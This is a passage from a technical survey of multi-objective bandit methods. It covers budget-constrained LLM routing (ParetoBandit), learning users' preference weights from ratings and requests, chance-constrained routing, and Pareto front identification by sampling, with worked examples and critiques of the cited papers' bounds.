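ParetoBandit converts each request into a list x of 26 numbers, 25 of them compressed from the output of the MiniLM encoder that BaRP also uses, and one a constant. For each model a, it fits a linear estimate of quality, θ_aᵀx, to the results that model has produced so far. It then picks the model with the highest value of

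θ_aᵀx + α√(xᵀA_a⁻¹x) − (λ_c + λ_t) · c̃_a.

The middle term is an exploration bonus like the one in Tsai and Tran's router, except that each model has its own matrix A_a. ParetoBandit also enlarges the bonus for models it hasn't called recently. In the last term, c̃_a is the model's listed price on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. The weight λ_c is fixed (0.3 by default, according to ParetoBandit's *API Reference*), and λ_t is the penalty that enforces the spending limit.

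The router keeps a smoothed record s of its spending, in which the latest request counts for 5% and the previous record for 95%. After each request it updates the penalty by

λ_(t+1) = λ_t + η(s/B − 1),

where B is the limit and η the step size, and keeps the result between 0 and 5. With a limit of $0.005, smoothed spending of $0.006 and a step size of 0.05, the penalty rises by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. It goes on rising by that much per request until spending comes down. When spending equals the limit, the penalty stays where it is, and when spending is below the limit, it falls.

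In Taberner-Miller's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Large and Gemini-2.5-Pro have average quality scores of 0.793, 0.923 and 0.932, and scaled prices of 0, 0.333 and 0.583. Ignoring the exploration bonus, the best choice for an average request changes from Gemini to Mistral when the penalty weight λ_c + λ_t passes 0.036, and from Mistral to Llama when it passes 0.39. Starting from the default fixed weight of 0.3, nine steps of 0.01 are enough to reach the second switch. That switch happens at a higher penalty weight for requests on which Mistral has a larger quality advantage over Llama.

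When the penalty is positive, a hard ceiling on the price per token also applies, and it falls as the penalty rises. The router removes every model above the ceiling before it compares scores. This guards against cases where a very expensive model would still score highest despite the penalty. The ceiling does not limit the total bill, which still doubles if the number of requests doubles at the same average cost.

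### Forgetting old evidence

A provider can change a model without telling anyone. If a router has recorded thousands of good answers from that model, a few hundred bad ones will barely lower its estimate of the model's quality. ParetoBandit therefore uses geometric forgetting, which multiplies the weight of all past observations by 0.997 with each new request. An observation loses half its weight after 231 requests.

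Forgetting old evidence keeps the router's estimates of every model fairly uncertain, so the exploration bonuses stay large and it keeps trying expensive models. In Taberner-Miller's tests, a version with forgetting but no spending control spent 2.62 times a tight limit, compared with 1.07 times for a version with neither. The budget penalty, by contrast, keeps the router from calling expensive models, so the old evidence about them fades without being replaced. If one of them improves, the router may not detect the change until the penalty falls.

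The spending record has a half-life of about 14 requests, so the router can react to a price rise long before its quality estimates change. Those estimates don't include costs, so a price change doesn't make them wrong.

Choosing the forgetting factor requires a guess about how often things will change. When Taberner-Miller tuned the router on unchanging data, no forgetting worked best. He chose 0.997 by also scoring each setting on a simulated failure of Mistral, and this value lowered performance on unchanging data by only about 0.08%.

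### Tests with changing prices and models

Taberner-Miller collected 11,983 prompts from nine public benchmarks and had all three models answer each one. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, scored the answers, with a weight of 0.4 on reasoning and 0.3 each on following instructions and clarity. Quality is therefore already a fixed scalarization of three objectives, and the router's operator cannot adjust the weights. The average cost per request is $0.000029 for Llama, $0.00053 for Mistral and $0.015 for Gemini, a range of about 530-fold.

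The router started with estimates from 8,374 of these prompts, weighted as if they were 1,164 observations. Taberner-Miller tested it on 1,824 others. When prices were stable, the router spent 98% to 100% of any limit low enough to restrict its spending. In the price test, Gemini became almost free after 608 requests and returned to its normal price after another 608. The table gives spending in each period as a multiple of the limit.

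| Router | $0.0003 limit: normal | price drop | restored | $0.0019 limit: normal | price drop | restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting, fixed cost weight | 1.07 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 3.07 | 0.14 | 3.26 |
| Same, told of the new prices | 1.07 | 0.99 | 1.44 | 3.07 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Forgetting, no spending control | 2.62 | 0.88 | 5.50 | 3.08 | 0.17 | 4.93 |
| ParetoBandit | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.95 |

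Only ParetoBandit stayed close to both limits at normal prices. When Gemini's price dropped, it also called Gemini more often, which raised average quality by 0.071 under the tight limit and by 0.018 under the loose one. Under bandit feedback, however, a router that never calls Gemini cannot learn from its bills that Gemini has become cheap. Someone has to update the listed price, and ParetoBandit has a function for this.

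In another test, Mistral's average quality fell to 0.75 while its price stayed the same. Under a limit of $0.00066, the router reacted slowly, reducing Mistral's share of requests from 71% to only 50% even though Mistral was now worse than Llama on average and cost 18 times as much. After Mistral recovered, its share rose only to 54%, and the router's quality in that period was 97.5% of its original level.

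Taberner-Miller also added a fourth model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which the router had no data on. The router sent it 20 requests unconditionally, then treated it like the others. When the new model was good and cheap, the router adopted it in all 80 runs, within about 142 requests. Its eventual share of requests ranged from 4.4% under the tight spending limit to 10.2% under the loose one. When Taberner-Miller made the model cheap but bad, the router rejected it in every run.

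### What the router gained over a fixed mix

The router stayed within its spending limits, but a random mix of models can do that too when prices are stable. The table compares ParetoBandit's quality at normal prices with that of the best such mix, calculated from the models' averages.

| Limit per request | ParetoBandit | Best random mix |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0003 | 0.875 | 0.863 |
| $0.00066 | 0.890 | 0.923 |
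| $0.0019 | 0.918 | 0.924 |
| None | 0.933 | 0.932 |

ParetoBandit clearly beats the mix only under the tightest limit. Even there it needs its initial data, since it scored 0.846 when it started without any. Under the $0.00066 limit, always calling Mistral would have cost less than the limit and scored much higher.

The likely reason is a few calls to Gemini. If 71% of requests went to Mistral and total spending was close to the limit, there was enough money left to send about 2% to Gemini, and the other 27% had to go to Llama. At the models' average scores, this mix gives about 0.89, which matches the result. The Gemini calls use about 40% of the money. The extra cost of one Gemini call would cover moving 29 requests from Llama to Mistral, which would add about 3.8 points of quality in total, while a single answer can gain at most one point.

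The logarithmic price scale probably contributes to this. Gemini costs 28 times as much as Mistral per request, but its scaled price is only 1.75 times as high, so the router can choose Gemini for a modest expected gain when the penalty is low. With the default smoothing, one Gemini call adds $0.00075 to the spending record, which is more than the whole limit. The penalty then pushes the following requests towards Llama.

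The quality scores also depend on the judge. Taberner-Miller had GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.7-Sonnet rescore the answers to 2,000 prompts. Both ranked the three models in the same order as DeepSeek-R1, but agreed with it on the best model for a given prompt only about half the time. A router that always picked the model DeepSeek-R1 scored highest would average 0.955 under GPT-4.1-mini, less than the 0.964 from calling Gemini every time. Under Claude, the averages would be 0.923 and 0.928. So, at least without a spending limit, much of the apparent benefit of choosing a model for each prompt disappears under another judge.

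None of these tests used live traffic. In the library's standard procedure, the router updates its spending record only when someone reports a quality score, and the report doesn't include the actual cost. The router instead logs an estimate, which assumes 600 output tokens by default. An operator should send actual costs directly to the budget controller if users rate few answers or if answers often exceed 600 tokens.

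Another weakness appeared in an outside test, where ParetoBandit underspent a large budget. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to a fixed total budget and ran it on about 29,000 RouterBench requests. With $5.34 to spend, it scored 14,293 in total, not far behind the 15,324 of the paper's own router, ADP-HT. With $80.04, it scored only 15,893, while a router that ignored costs scored 20,341. The adapted version kept the fixed cost weight of 0.3, which probably explains the underspending. Qin and colleagues caution that differences in implementation and tuning also affect their comparisons.

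### When a limit and a weight pick the same point

In the simplest case, a spending limit and a cost weight are two ways to specify the same point on the Pareto front. The policy with the highest average quality at an average cost of at most B also maximizes quality minus λ times cost, for a suitable λ. This λ is the shadow price of the budget, the extra quality that one more dollar would buy. The equivalence requires that only averages matter, that the router can choose among models at random, and that the models and requests don't change.

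Even then, a weight may not identify the point. Suppose all requests were alike, so Llama and Mistral always had their average scores and costs. The shadow price would be about 260 points of quality per dollar for every limit between the two models' costs, so the weight would not determine the mix, just as it didn't between arms A and C. A limit of $0.0003 would determine it, with 54% of requests going to Mistral. ParetoBandit can produce such a mix because its penalty moves back and forth around the point where the two models tie.

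Without random mixing between arms, a limit such as a minimum on harmlessness can also select an arm that no linear weighting would. Suppose arms A, B and C score (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) on two objectives. Maximizing the first objective with a minimum of 0.4 on the second selects B, which no linear weighting would select. If mixing is allowed, choosing A 60% of the time and C 40% meets the minimum on average and scores 0.6 on the first objective, compared with B's 0.4.

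A router with a fixed weight keeps the same exchange rate between quality and money when conditions change, so its spending varies. If one week's requests are unusually hard, it spends more. Under a binding spending limit, the router can't spend more, so quality falls and the exchange rate changes. A limit suits an operator with a fixed budget, while a weight suits one who knows what a good answer is worth. A shared limit cannot replace a preference vector for each user, because it makes the model one user gets depend on what other users have just spent.

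The equivalence fails more seriously when service ends once a total budget runs out. Qin and colleagues give an example with two models and a budget of 7.5. The predictable model costs 4 and solves a task with probability 0.75. The risky one always succeeds and usually costs 1, but with probability 0.2 it costs 9 and ends service after that task. The risky model has the higher success rate and the lower average cost, 2.6, so a router with any fixed cost weight selects it. With three tasks left, however, starting with the predictable model solves 2.55 tasks on average, compared with 2.44 when starting with the risky one. With seven or more tasks left, it is again better to start with the risky model, because the predictable one uses up money that would pay for several cheap calls.

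If future rewards are also unpredictable, no algorithm can be sure of spending a total budget well. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) considers a budget that covers half the rounds and an action that earns 0.5 each time in the first half. In the second half, the action earns either 1 or nothing. The learner has to decide how much to save before it knows which, and in at least one case it earns less than the best fixed mix of actions by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. A limit on average spending mostly avoids this decision, because it doesn't let the router save large sums for later.

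Taberner-Miller says that the usual regret guarantees do not carry over to ParetoBandit. One reason is that its estimates rest on roughly the last 333 requests, so their errors never shrink to zero even if nothing changes. Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, do prove a bound for a router that learns from the last W requests and has a fixed total capacity. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret over T requests is at most on the order of

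W + T√(s/(ρW)) + WV + √T,

where s is the number of request features that matter, V the total change in the models' behavior, and ρ the share of requests on which the router sees every model's result. A longer window reduces noise but keeps more outdated evidence. Eight times as much change makes the best window about four times shorter.

This bound is relative to a policy that also can't save capacity for later. More importantly, it relies on seeing every model's result on some requests, which ordinary bandit feedback doesn't provide. In Lee and Wong's simulation, the router achieved about 97% to 98% of the value of a router that knew each model's true averages, but it saw every model's result on at least 28% of requests. A real service would have to pay to generate and grade those extra answers.

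## Learning how a user weighs the objectives

BaRP can match a user's trade-off only if the user states it as a preference vector. Most people could not say whether their weight on price is 0.3 or 0.4, but their ratings and requests contain evidence about it. A bandit learner can use this evidence to estimate the weights while it learns how the arms perform.

### What one policy for everyone costs

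Suppose one user has weights (0.9, 0.1) and another has (0.1, 0.9), and the learner can choose between arms A (1, 0) and C (0, 1) from the earlier example. Both arms have zero Pareto regret, but the first user gets 0.8 more from A than from C, and the second gets 0.8 less.

A policy that treats both users alike pulls A in some fraction p of the rounds. The first user then loses 0.8(1 − p) per round compared with always getting A, and the second loses 0.8p compared with always getting C. The losses add up to 0.8 whatever p is, so at least one user loses at least 0.4 per round, or 400 over 1,000 rounds.

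Cao and colleagues prove more generally that, for any algorithm whose choices don't depend on preferences, some users' regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their simplest proof uses the same two arms and two users who each care about only one objective. If the algorithm does well for the first user, the share of rounds in which it pulls C shrinks toward zero. It makes the same choices for the second user, who therefore loses almost a full point per round.

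The result holds whenever no single arm is best on every objective. Cao and colleagues require only that the Pareto front contain at least two arms, which is slightly too weak under their definition of dominance. That definition puts arms worth (1, 0) and (1, 1) both on the front, yet always pulling the second is optimal for every user.

### A fairness rule chosen by the platform

Earlier bandit research often resolved such conflicts with one fixed rule for everyone. In *Multi-objective Bandits*, Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2017) used the generalized Gini index, a measure from the economics of inequality. It sorts an outcome's scores from worst to best and gives the worst score the largest weight. With weights of 0.7 for the worst score and 0.3 for the best, A and C are each worth 0.3, while arm B from the earlier example, which yields (0.4, 0.4), is worth 0.4. Tossing a coin between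 A and C gives an average outcome of (0.5, 0.5), which is worth 0.5. Because the weights apply to ranks rather than particular objectives, they cannot express that someone cares more about quality than about cost.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues' algorithm learns how often to pull each arm, and its average regret per round shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T rounds. They tested it on simulated data and on an electric battery whose cells should wear out evenly. A symmetric rule suits the battery because nobody prefers one cell to another.

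In 2020, researchers at the music-streaming company Spotify extended the method to contextual bandits. Their objectives included listeners' behavior (such as clicks and streams), exposure for artists, and the platform's own promotions. On simulated data and a large set of Spotify recommendations, their algorithm found better policies than the existing methods they compared it with. *Mostra* (Bugliarello, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2022) gave the platform's designers control over the balance between such objectives.

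For the two users above, the fairness rule leads to the coin toss, which gives each of them 0.5 per round. No common policy can do better for whichever user is worse off, but a policy that used each user's weights would give both of them 0.9, a gain of 0.4 per round.

The music example is different because its objectives matter to different people. Many listeners probably put no weight on exposure for artists, so a recommender that learned their weights perfectly would ignore it. Learned weights make sense when the user bears the consequences of the trade-off. When one group gains at another's expense, somebody has to choose a rule for balancing their interests, and the generalized Gini index at least makes that choice explicit.

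### When users reveal their weights afterwards

Cao and colleagues study two kinds of feedback. In both, the learner sees the whole reward vector of the arm it chose, and the user's weights vary randomly between rounds with a fixed average. The weights don't have to sum to one.

They call preferences unknown if the user reveals the current weights only after the learner has chosen. For example, someone who receives a film recommendation might reply that they prefer visually stunning films. They call preferences hidden if the user never reveals the weights and gives only an overall rating, which is the weighted sum of the scores. If the user stated the weights before the choice, the learner could apply them and would face an ordinary bandit problem with one score.

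The algorithm for unknown preferences, PRUCB-UP, takes three steps in each round:

1. It estimates the user's weights by averaging all the weights the user has revealed so far.
2. It estimates each arm's score on every objective by averaging the results from all users who received that arm.
3. It adds √(log(t/α)/N) to each estimated score, where t is the round, N the number of times it has pulled the arm and α a constant. It then multiplies the scores by the estimated weights, adds them up and picks the arm with the highest total.

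Suppose that in round 1,000 a user's estimated weights are (0.7, 0.3) and α is 1. One arm has average scores of (0.6, 0.2) after 100 pulls, so its weighted score is 0.48 and its bonus is 0.26. Another has (0.5, 0.3) after 25 pulls, which gives a weighted score of 0.44 and a bonus of 0.53. The algorithm picks the second arm because it might still be much better.

The weights get no bonus of their own. The user reveals them whichever arm the learner picks, so exploring would not improve the estimate.

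For one user, the regret is at most on the order of

Σ (δ² log T + D²δ²‖Δ_i‖²) / η_i,

plus a constant. The sum runs over every arm i except the user's best one. Δ_i is the difference between the best arm's average reward vector and arm i's, ‖Δ_i‖ is its length, and η_i is the same difference after weighting, so it is what the user loses each time the learner pulls arm i. D is the number of objectives, and δ is an upper limit on the sum of the weights. Only the first term grows with the number of rounds T. The second is the price of not knowing the weights at the start, and it stays fixed however long the learner runs.

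### Inferring hidden weights from overall ratings

Linear regression, the obvious method, works badly for inferring a hotel guest's weights from the separate and overall ratings, because random changes in the weights change the overall rating more when the separate ratings are high. If both weights rise by 0.1, the overall rating rises by 0.16 for a hotel rated (0.8, 0.8) but by only 0.04 for one rated (0.2, 0.2).

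Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a user whose true average weights are (0.5, 0.5). Regression estimated the weights as (0.44, 0.57) from 80 ratings of the poor hotel and as (0.23, 0.77) from 80 ratings of the good one. Ratings of bad hotels can therefore give a better estimate of a user's preferences than ratings of good ones.

The algorithm for this case, PRUCB-HP, corrects for the problem by weighting each rating by ω/‖r‖² in the regression, where r is the vector of separate scores and ω is a constant. A rating of the poor hotel then counts sixteen times as much as a rating of the good one. In tests with 20 to 200 ratings, the weighted regression always came closer to the user's true weights than ordinary regression did.

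The algorithm then picks the arm with the highest value of

ĉᵀr̂_i + b_i‖ĉ‖₁ + β√(zᵀV⁻¹z).

The first term is the estimated weights ĉ multiplied by the arm's estimated scores r̂_i. The second is the usual bonus for arms with few pulls, where b_i = √(log(t/α)/N_i) and ‖ĉ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the estimated weights. The third is a bonus for arms that would improve the estimate of the weights, where z is r̂_i with b_i added to every score, V summarizes the reward vectors seen so far, and β sets the size of the bonus. If the learner has pulled only arms like B, whose ratings don't show how the weight is divided among the objectives, this term gives arm A a large bonus, even if the learner already knows exactly what A yields.

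With high probability, the regret for one user is at most on the order of

RD√(ωT) + RD√(ωDKT/λ) + √(KT) + M,

leaving out logarithmic factors. K is the number of arms, R limits how much the weights fluctuate, and λ is a constant that stabilizes the regression. M is a number of early rounds during which the estimates may still be unreliable. Cao and colleagues summarize the bound as growing like D√T, but ω must be at least D, so the second term actually grows like D²√(KT).

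This bound is weak evidence for the method. M doesn't depend on T, but with the settings of the main experiment (25 arms, eight objectives and a reward variance of 0.01), it comes to about 100 billion rounds. An ordinary bandit algorithm that ran separately for each user and used only overall ratings would already have a bound of about √(KT), which is the third term alone.

The practical advantage should come from sharing data between guests, which the bound doesn't reflect. Each guest's ratings improve the estimates of a hotel's cleanliness and location for all other guests. With a separate algorithm for each guest, every new guest would have to try every hotel.

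### How the two algorithms performed

The experiments used simulated users over 5,000 rounds, with ten repetitions. The test with unknown preferences had five arms with eight objectives. The competing algorithms either weighted all objectives equally or picked at random from the estimated Pareto front, and their regret grew linearly. PRUCB-UP did only slightly worse than a version that knew the average weights from the start.

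To test hidden preferences, Cao and colleagues simulated five users and 25 arms in five blocks. The blocks rotated among the users, so each user chose from a different block each time. PRUCB-HP had clearly lower regret than all the other algorithms. One competitor, a version of the linear bandit algorithm OFUL, also estimates each user's weights, but with ordinary regression and random exploration, so PRUCB-HP's advantage doesn't come only from taking preferences into account.

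Two others, UCB and MOSS, learned from overall ratings alone. In describing the experiment, Cao and colleagues don't say whether each user had a separate copy, so it is unclear how much sharing data helped. They also set β to less than a thirtieth of what their theory requires, so the results show how a much less cautious version performs.

### Priorities stated in the request

Users often volunteer some information about how they weigh the objectives, for example by asking for a "cheap and clean hotel". *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) uses such requests as evidence about the weights. The system turns each request into a ranked list of the objectives the user mentioned, such as price first and cleanliness second, without asking the user any questions.

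They assume these lists follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings. A user with weights c names objective d first with probability e^(c_d) / Σ_k e^(c_k), where the sum runs over all objectives. The user then picks the second objective from the remaining ones in the same way, and so on.

As in the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of each ranking depends only on the differences between the weights. Users with weights (2, 1) and (4, 3) both rank the first objective higher 73% of the time. Suppose two arms are worth (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.9). The first user values these at 2 and 1.7, and the second at 4 and 4.3, so they should get different arms. A learner can't tell the two users apart from any number of rankings, and Cao and colleagues prove that a learner that estimates weights from rankings alone can have linear regret.

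Requiring the weights to sum to one would solve the problem, because the differences between the weights would then determine them. But it would make the model implausible, since a user with weights (0.9, 0.1) would name the less important objective first 31% of the time. The model also assumes that people with larger weights rank more consistently, and it isn't clear that real users do.

Their algorithm, MO-PQUCB, therefore combines rankings with overall ratings. It chooses weights that predict the ratings well and stay close to the estimate from the rankings. It barely penalizes adding the same amount to every weight, so the ratings determine the overall level of the weights. It then picks an arm using the same two kinds of bonus as PRUCB-HP.

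For one user, the regret is at most on the order of

(√(D³/m) + B√(D³K)) · √(T log T),

where m is the average number of objectives per request and B the largest possible weight. Naming more objectives reduces only the first term. The table shows how the bounds for the different methods grow with the number of rounds. The one for PRUCB-UP also depends on how far apart the arms are.

| Method | Evidence about the weights | Growth of regret |
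|---|---|---|
| Any method that ignores preferences | None | T |
| PRUCB-UP | Weights revealed after each choice | log T |
| PRUCB-HP | Overall ratings | √T · log T |
| MO-PQUCB | Overall ratings and requests | √(T log T) |

At 20,000 rounds, requests lower the growth term from about 1,400 to 445, although the constants in front of these terms also differ.

Cao and colleagues tested MO-PQUCB on simulated data and on two sets of reviews. The TripAdvisor set covered 62 hotels, six aspects such as cleanliness and location, and the ten most active users. The BeerAdvocate set covered 167 beers, four aspects and 14 users. The reviews supplied only each arm's average scores and each user's weights, and a simulation generated everything else. MO-PQUCB had the lowest regret in all three tests, ahead of their earlier algorithm. But by default, every simulated request ranked all the objectives, which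 real requests rarely do. In a test with 20 objectives, regret was higher when users named only their top priority, but naming five or ten recovered much of the benefit of a full ranking.

### When the system misreads some requests

People sometimes phrase requests badly, and language models sometimes misread them. Cao and colleagues model both errors by assuming that, with probability ε, a ranking reflects the user's weights assigned to the wrong objectives. An adversary may choose how to shuffle the weights.

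If about half the rankings are wrong, no method can recover the weights. With two objectives, swapping half the rankings makes a user who prefers quality look exactly like one who prefers low cost. When a smaller fraction ε of the rankings is wrong, the error after L complete rankings is at least on the order of 1/((1 − 2ε)√(DL)). At ε = 0.4, this bound is five times as high as with no wrong rankings, so the learner needs 25 times as many rankings to compensate.

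Their robust version gives each ranking its own correction to the weights and penalizes the size of every correction. Most corrections shrink to zero, but a ranking that clashes with the others gets a large correction and so has little effect on the user's estimated weights. The regret for each user then grows as √(T log T) + √(εT) · log T. For a fixed ε, the second term eventually grows as fast as PRUCB-HP's regret, so requests no longer improve the growth rate. Requests still improve it if ε is at most about 1/log T, which is 10% at 20,000 rounds, ignoring constants. The algorithm also must know roughly how large ε is, because it relies more on ratings when more rankings are wrong.

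In the simulated test, the robust version still had the lowest regret with ε = 0.2. Cao and colleagues also ran a hotel test in which one language model wrote requests based on a user's ranking of six objectives, and a second copy inferred the ranking from the text. In one example, the request mentioned cleanliness, quiet and service. The second copy ranked the first four objectives correctly but swapped the last two, value and location, which the request hadn't mentioned. With five language models, the algorithm had much lower regret than methods that ignored preferences, and its regret rose only gradually as the requests became vaguer or less accurate.

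Some people find it hard to put their priorities into words. For them, *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) infers the weights from comparisons between responses.

### Keeping a user satisfied with high probability

A router can give a user a run of bad answers while it is still learning the user's weights. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2026) presents a router that limits this risk. The user marks each answer as satisfactory or not, and the router is designed to spend as little as possible while keeping the share of satisfactory answers above a threshold with high probability. Most of the paper's tests required at least a 95% chance that at least 80% of 1,000 answers would be satisfactory.

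This is stricter than requiring 80% on average. A router with an 80% chance of giving a satisfactory answer each time would miss the target in almost half of all runs. It would need about an 82% chance per answer to meet the target in 95% of runs.

The router describes each pairing of a request with a model by a list of features x. It estimates the chance of a satisfactory answer as σ(xᵀθ), where σ is the logistic function and θ contains the user's weights on the features. This resembles Cao and colleagues' hidden preferences, except that the feedback is a yes or no instead of a rating. The router adds an exploration bonus to get an upper confidence bound U, and picks the model with the lowest value of

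cost − λU.

The multiplier λ starts at zero and changes after every answer by

η(1 − ε + ρ − Y),

but never falls below zero. Here 1 − ε is the threshold, Y is 1 for a satisfactory answer and 0 otherwise, η is the step size and ρ is a safety buffer. ParetoBandit's penalty rises when the router spends too much, whereas this multiplier rises when too many answers are unsatisfactory. With the settings for 1,000 requests, ρ is about 0.047, so one bad answer raises λ by as much as five or six good ones lower it.

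The router met the target in almost all trials with the buffer, but missed it in nearly every trial without it. The misses occur because λ starts at zero, so the router begins with cheap models and falls behind the target. It then needs a positive λ to keep choosing better models, but without a buffer, a positive λ at the end means that the router is still behind. A router in the style of BaRP also missed the target, as expected for a method without a quality threshold, but so did a router that controlled only average satisfaction.

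Anjarlekar and colleagues prove that their router meets the target with the required probability, and that its extra cost compared with an ideal router grows roughly as √T. The proof requires a fallback model that is known to satisfy the user at a rate above the threshold. The closer that rate is to the threshold, the weaker the cost bound.

The proof also applies only to long runs. For 1,000 requests, its formula gives a buffer of 0.47, which would set the target at 127% satisfactory answers. The target falls below 100% only for runs longer than about 5,500 requests, all from the same user. In the experiments, Anjarlekar and colleagues used a tenth of the buffer the formula gives and multiplied the exploration bonus by 0.005. The good results therefore come from tuning, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

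They also tested the router on 100 real requests and five language models. A sixth model scored every answer on correctness, relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and safety, and a fixed weighting of these scores simulated the user's satisfaction. The router called the cheapest model, Qwen3.8-27B, more often with a looser threshold and relied more on DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a stricter one. But the features in this test were scores of finished answers. A live router has to choose before any model has answered, so it would need to predict those scores.

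In a final simulation, three users with different weights sent the same requests. One router learned each user's weights separately, and another pooled the users' feedback. Both met the threshold, and users were no less satisfied with the pooled router, but it cost more for every user because it had to buy more expensive answers to keep them satisfied.

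## Finding which options lie on the Pareto front by sampling

In early vaccine research, developers measure several immune markers without knowing which of them protect against the disease, so there may be no preferences to learn yet about how to weigh them. They can still look for the whole Pareto front, which contains a best candidate however much each marker turns out to matter.

Pareto set identification means finding this front by sampling arms. The learner chooses which arm to pull, observes that arm's noisy reward vector, and decides when to stop. It aims to use as few pulls as possible while returning the correct set with probability at least 1 − δ. It has to classify every arm as on or off the front, whereas finding one arm on the front is enough to avoid Pareto regret. Estimating a front from logged decisions is a different problem, because the learner can't choose which arms to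 test.

### What makes an arm hard to classify

Auer, Chiang and colleagues (2016), in *Pareto Front Identification from Stochastic Bandit Feedback*, showed that the number of pulls needed depends on a gap for each arm. As an example, we can add a fourth arm, D (0.3, 0.3), to the earlier arms A (1, 0), B (0.4, 0.4) and C (0, 1).

B dominates D, and D would need 0.1 more on both objectives to stop being dominated. D's gap is therefore 0.1, the same as its Pareto gap.

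Arms on the front have a Pareto gap of zero, but they still take effort to classify, because the learner has to rule out that another arm dominates them. Each front arm therefore has a separate gap, found by comparing it with every other arm and taking the smallest result. For two front arms, the result is the smaller of the amounts by which each would have to rise on all objectives to match or beat the other everywhere. A would have to rise by 0.4 to match or beat B, and B by 0.6 to match or beat A, so the result is 0.4. For a front arm and a dominated arm, the result is the amount the front arm would have to rise to dominate the other, plus the dominated arm's Pareto gap. This gives 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 for A and D, but only 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 for B and D.

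| Arm | Average scores | On the front? | Gap | 1/gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | Yes | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| B | (0.4, 0.4) | Yes | 0.1 | 100 |
| C | (0, 1) | Yes | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| D | (0.3, 0.3) | No | 0.1 | 100 |

The number of pulls grows as the sum of the last column times log(1/δ), ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Auer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better. The sum is 212.5 here. Without D, the three remaining gaps would all be 0.4 and the sum would be 18.75, so adding D, a useless arm just behind the front, makes the task about 11 times harder.

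Often an approximate answer is enough. The learner may then return the whole front plus extra arms with gaps of at most ε. Gaps below ε count as ε in the sum, so setting ε = 0.2 reduces the sum from 212.5 to 62.5.

### Eliminating arms with confidence bounds

Auer and colleagues' algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each arm's score on each objective. It rejects an arm if another arm beats it on every objective by more than the sum of their two intervals' half-widths. It accepts an arm if that arm beats each remaining arm by more than this sum on at least one objective. The algorithm keeps sampling an accepted arm as long as that arm might dominate an unclassified one.

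Suppose the half-width after N pulls is 4.3/√N, and the observed averages happen to equal the true ones. A passes the acceptance test after about 205 pulls, when its lead of 0.6 over B on the first objective becomes clear. The algorithm keeps pulling A up to about 820 times, because until then A might still dominate D. The same holds for C. B and D differ by only 0.1, so they need about 7,400 pulls each, after which the algorithm rejects D and accepts B. The total is about 16,400 pulls, compared with 29,600 if all four arms received 7,400.

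Keeping accepted arms in the comparison prevents a mistake that cannot happen with only one objective. If D scored (0.3, 0.1), B would be 0.3 ahead of it on the second objective but only 0.1 ahead on the first. B would pass the acceptance test long before the algorithm could reject D. If the algorithm then discarded B, no remaining arm would dominate D, and the algorithm would include D in its answer.

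### When arms share features

Classifying arms one by one takes many samples when there are hundreds of them. Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025), in *Bandit Pareto Set Identification in a Multi-Output Linear Model*, assume that each arm has known features and that its average on each objective is a weighted sum of them. Each objective has its own weights, which are unknown but the same for all arms. One of their datasets describes 259 designs for the communication network on a chip by four features, and scores them on energy use and running time. The learner only has to estimate eight weights instead of 518 averages, and testing one design also provides evidence about the others.

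The GEGE algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it selects a mix of arms that minimizes the largest uncertainty about any remaining arm. It then estimates the weights and gaps, and accepts or rejects every arm whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold. The threshold halves each round. It is half as high for rejecting an arm as for accepting one, so GEGE tends to remove dominated arms before the arms that dominate them. If the smallest gap is 0.1, GEGE needs at most four rounds. Having so few rounds suits clinical trials, where measuring a treatment's effects can take a long time.

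The number of pulls depends on the sum of 1/gap² over only the h arms with the smallest gaps, which here means four chip designs instead of 259. In 500 simulated runs on the chip data, GEGE needed far fewer samples than either APE, which ignores the features, or PAL, which uses them differently. When the number of samples was fixed in advance, GEGE lowered the probability of a wrong answer by up to 0.5 compared with an algorithm that doesn't use features. These guarantees hold only if the scores are linear in the features. If a design's scores aren't, GEGE may misclassify it however many samples it takes.

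*Learning the Pareto Front Using Bootstrapped Observation Samples* (Kim, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2025) uses the same linear model, but its algorithm, PFIwR, is also designed to keep Pareto regret low during the search. This matters to an online shop, for example, which loses customers if it experiments by showing them poor products. PFIwR sets aside a slowly growing number of rounds for exploration. In the other rounds, it pulls an undecided arm that currently looks undominated and combines the new result with a stored one from exploration. It also estimates results for what it did not test, with a correction that keeps the estimates right on average.

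Kim and colleagues compared PFIwR with Auer and colleagues' algorithm on a dataset of settings for the LLVM compiler. Both gave a valid approximate front in all 500 runs. PFIwR usually needed fewer samples, and its regret was much lower.

The theory behind PFIwR is less convincing. Kim and colleagues state that the error for every arm shrinks roughly as 1/√t after t rounds, although the number of exploration rounds grows only as log t. That can't be true of an arm that shares no features with the arms the learner is pulling, because reusing old samples adds no information about it. They illustrate the result with three arms that share no features, pulling each about 17 times and then only the best one. With noise of 0.1 per pull, the average of 17 pulls has a typical error of 0.024, and reusing those samples can't reduce it. Their plots show the estimates for the other two arms improving,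 probably because their estimator starts out biased toward zero and reuse removes the bias.

### Adding minimum standards

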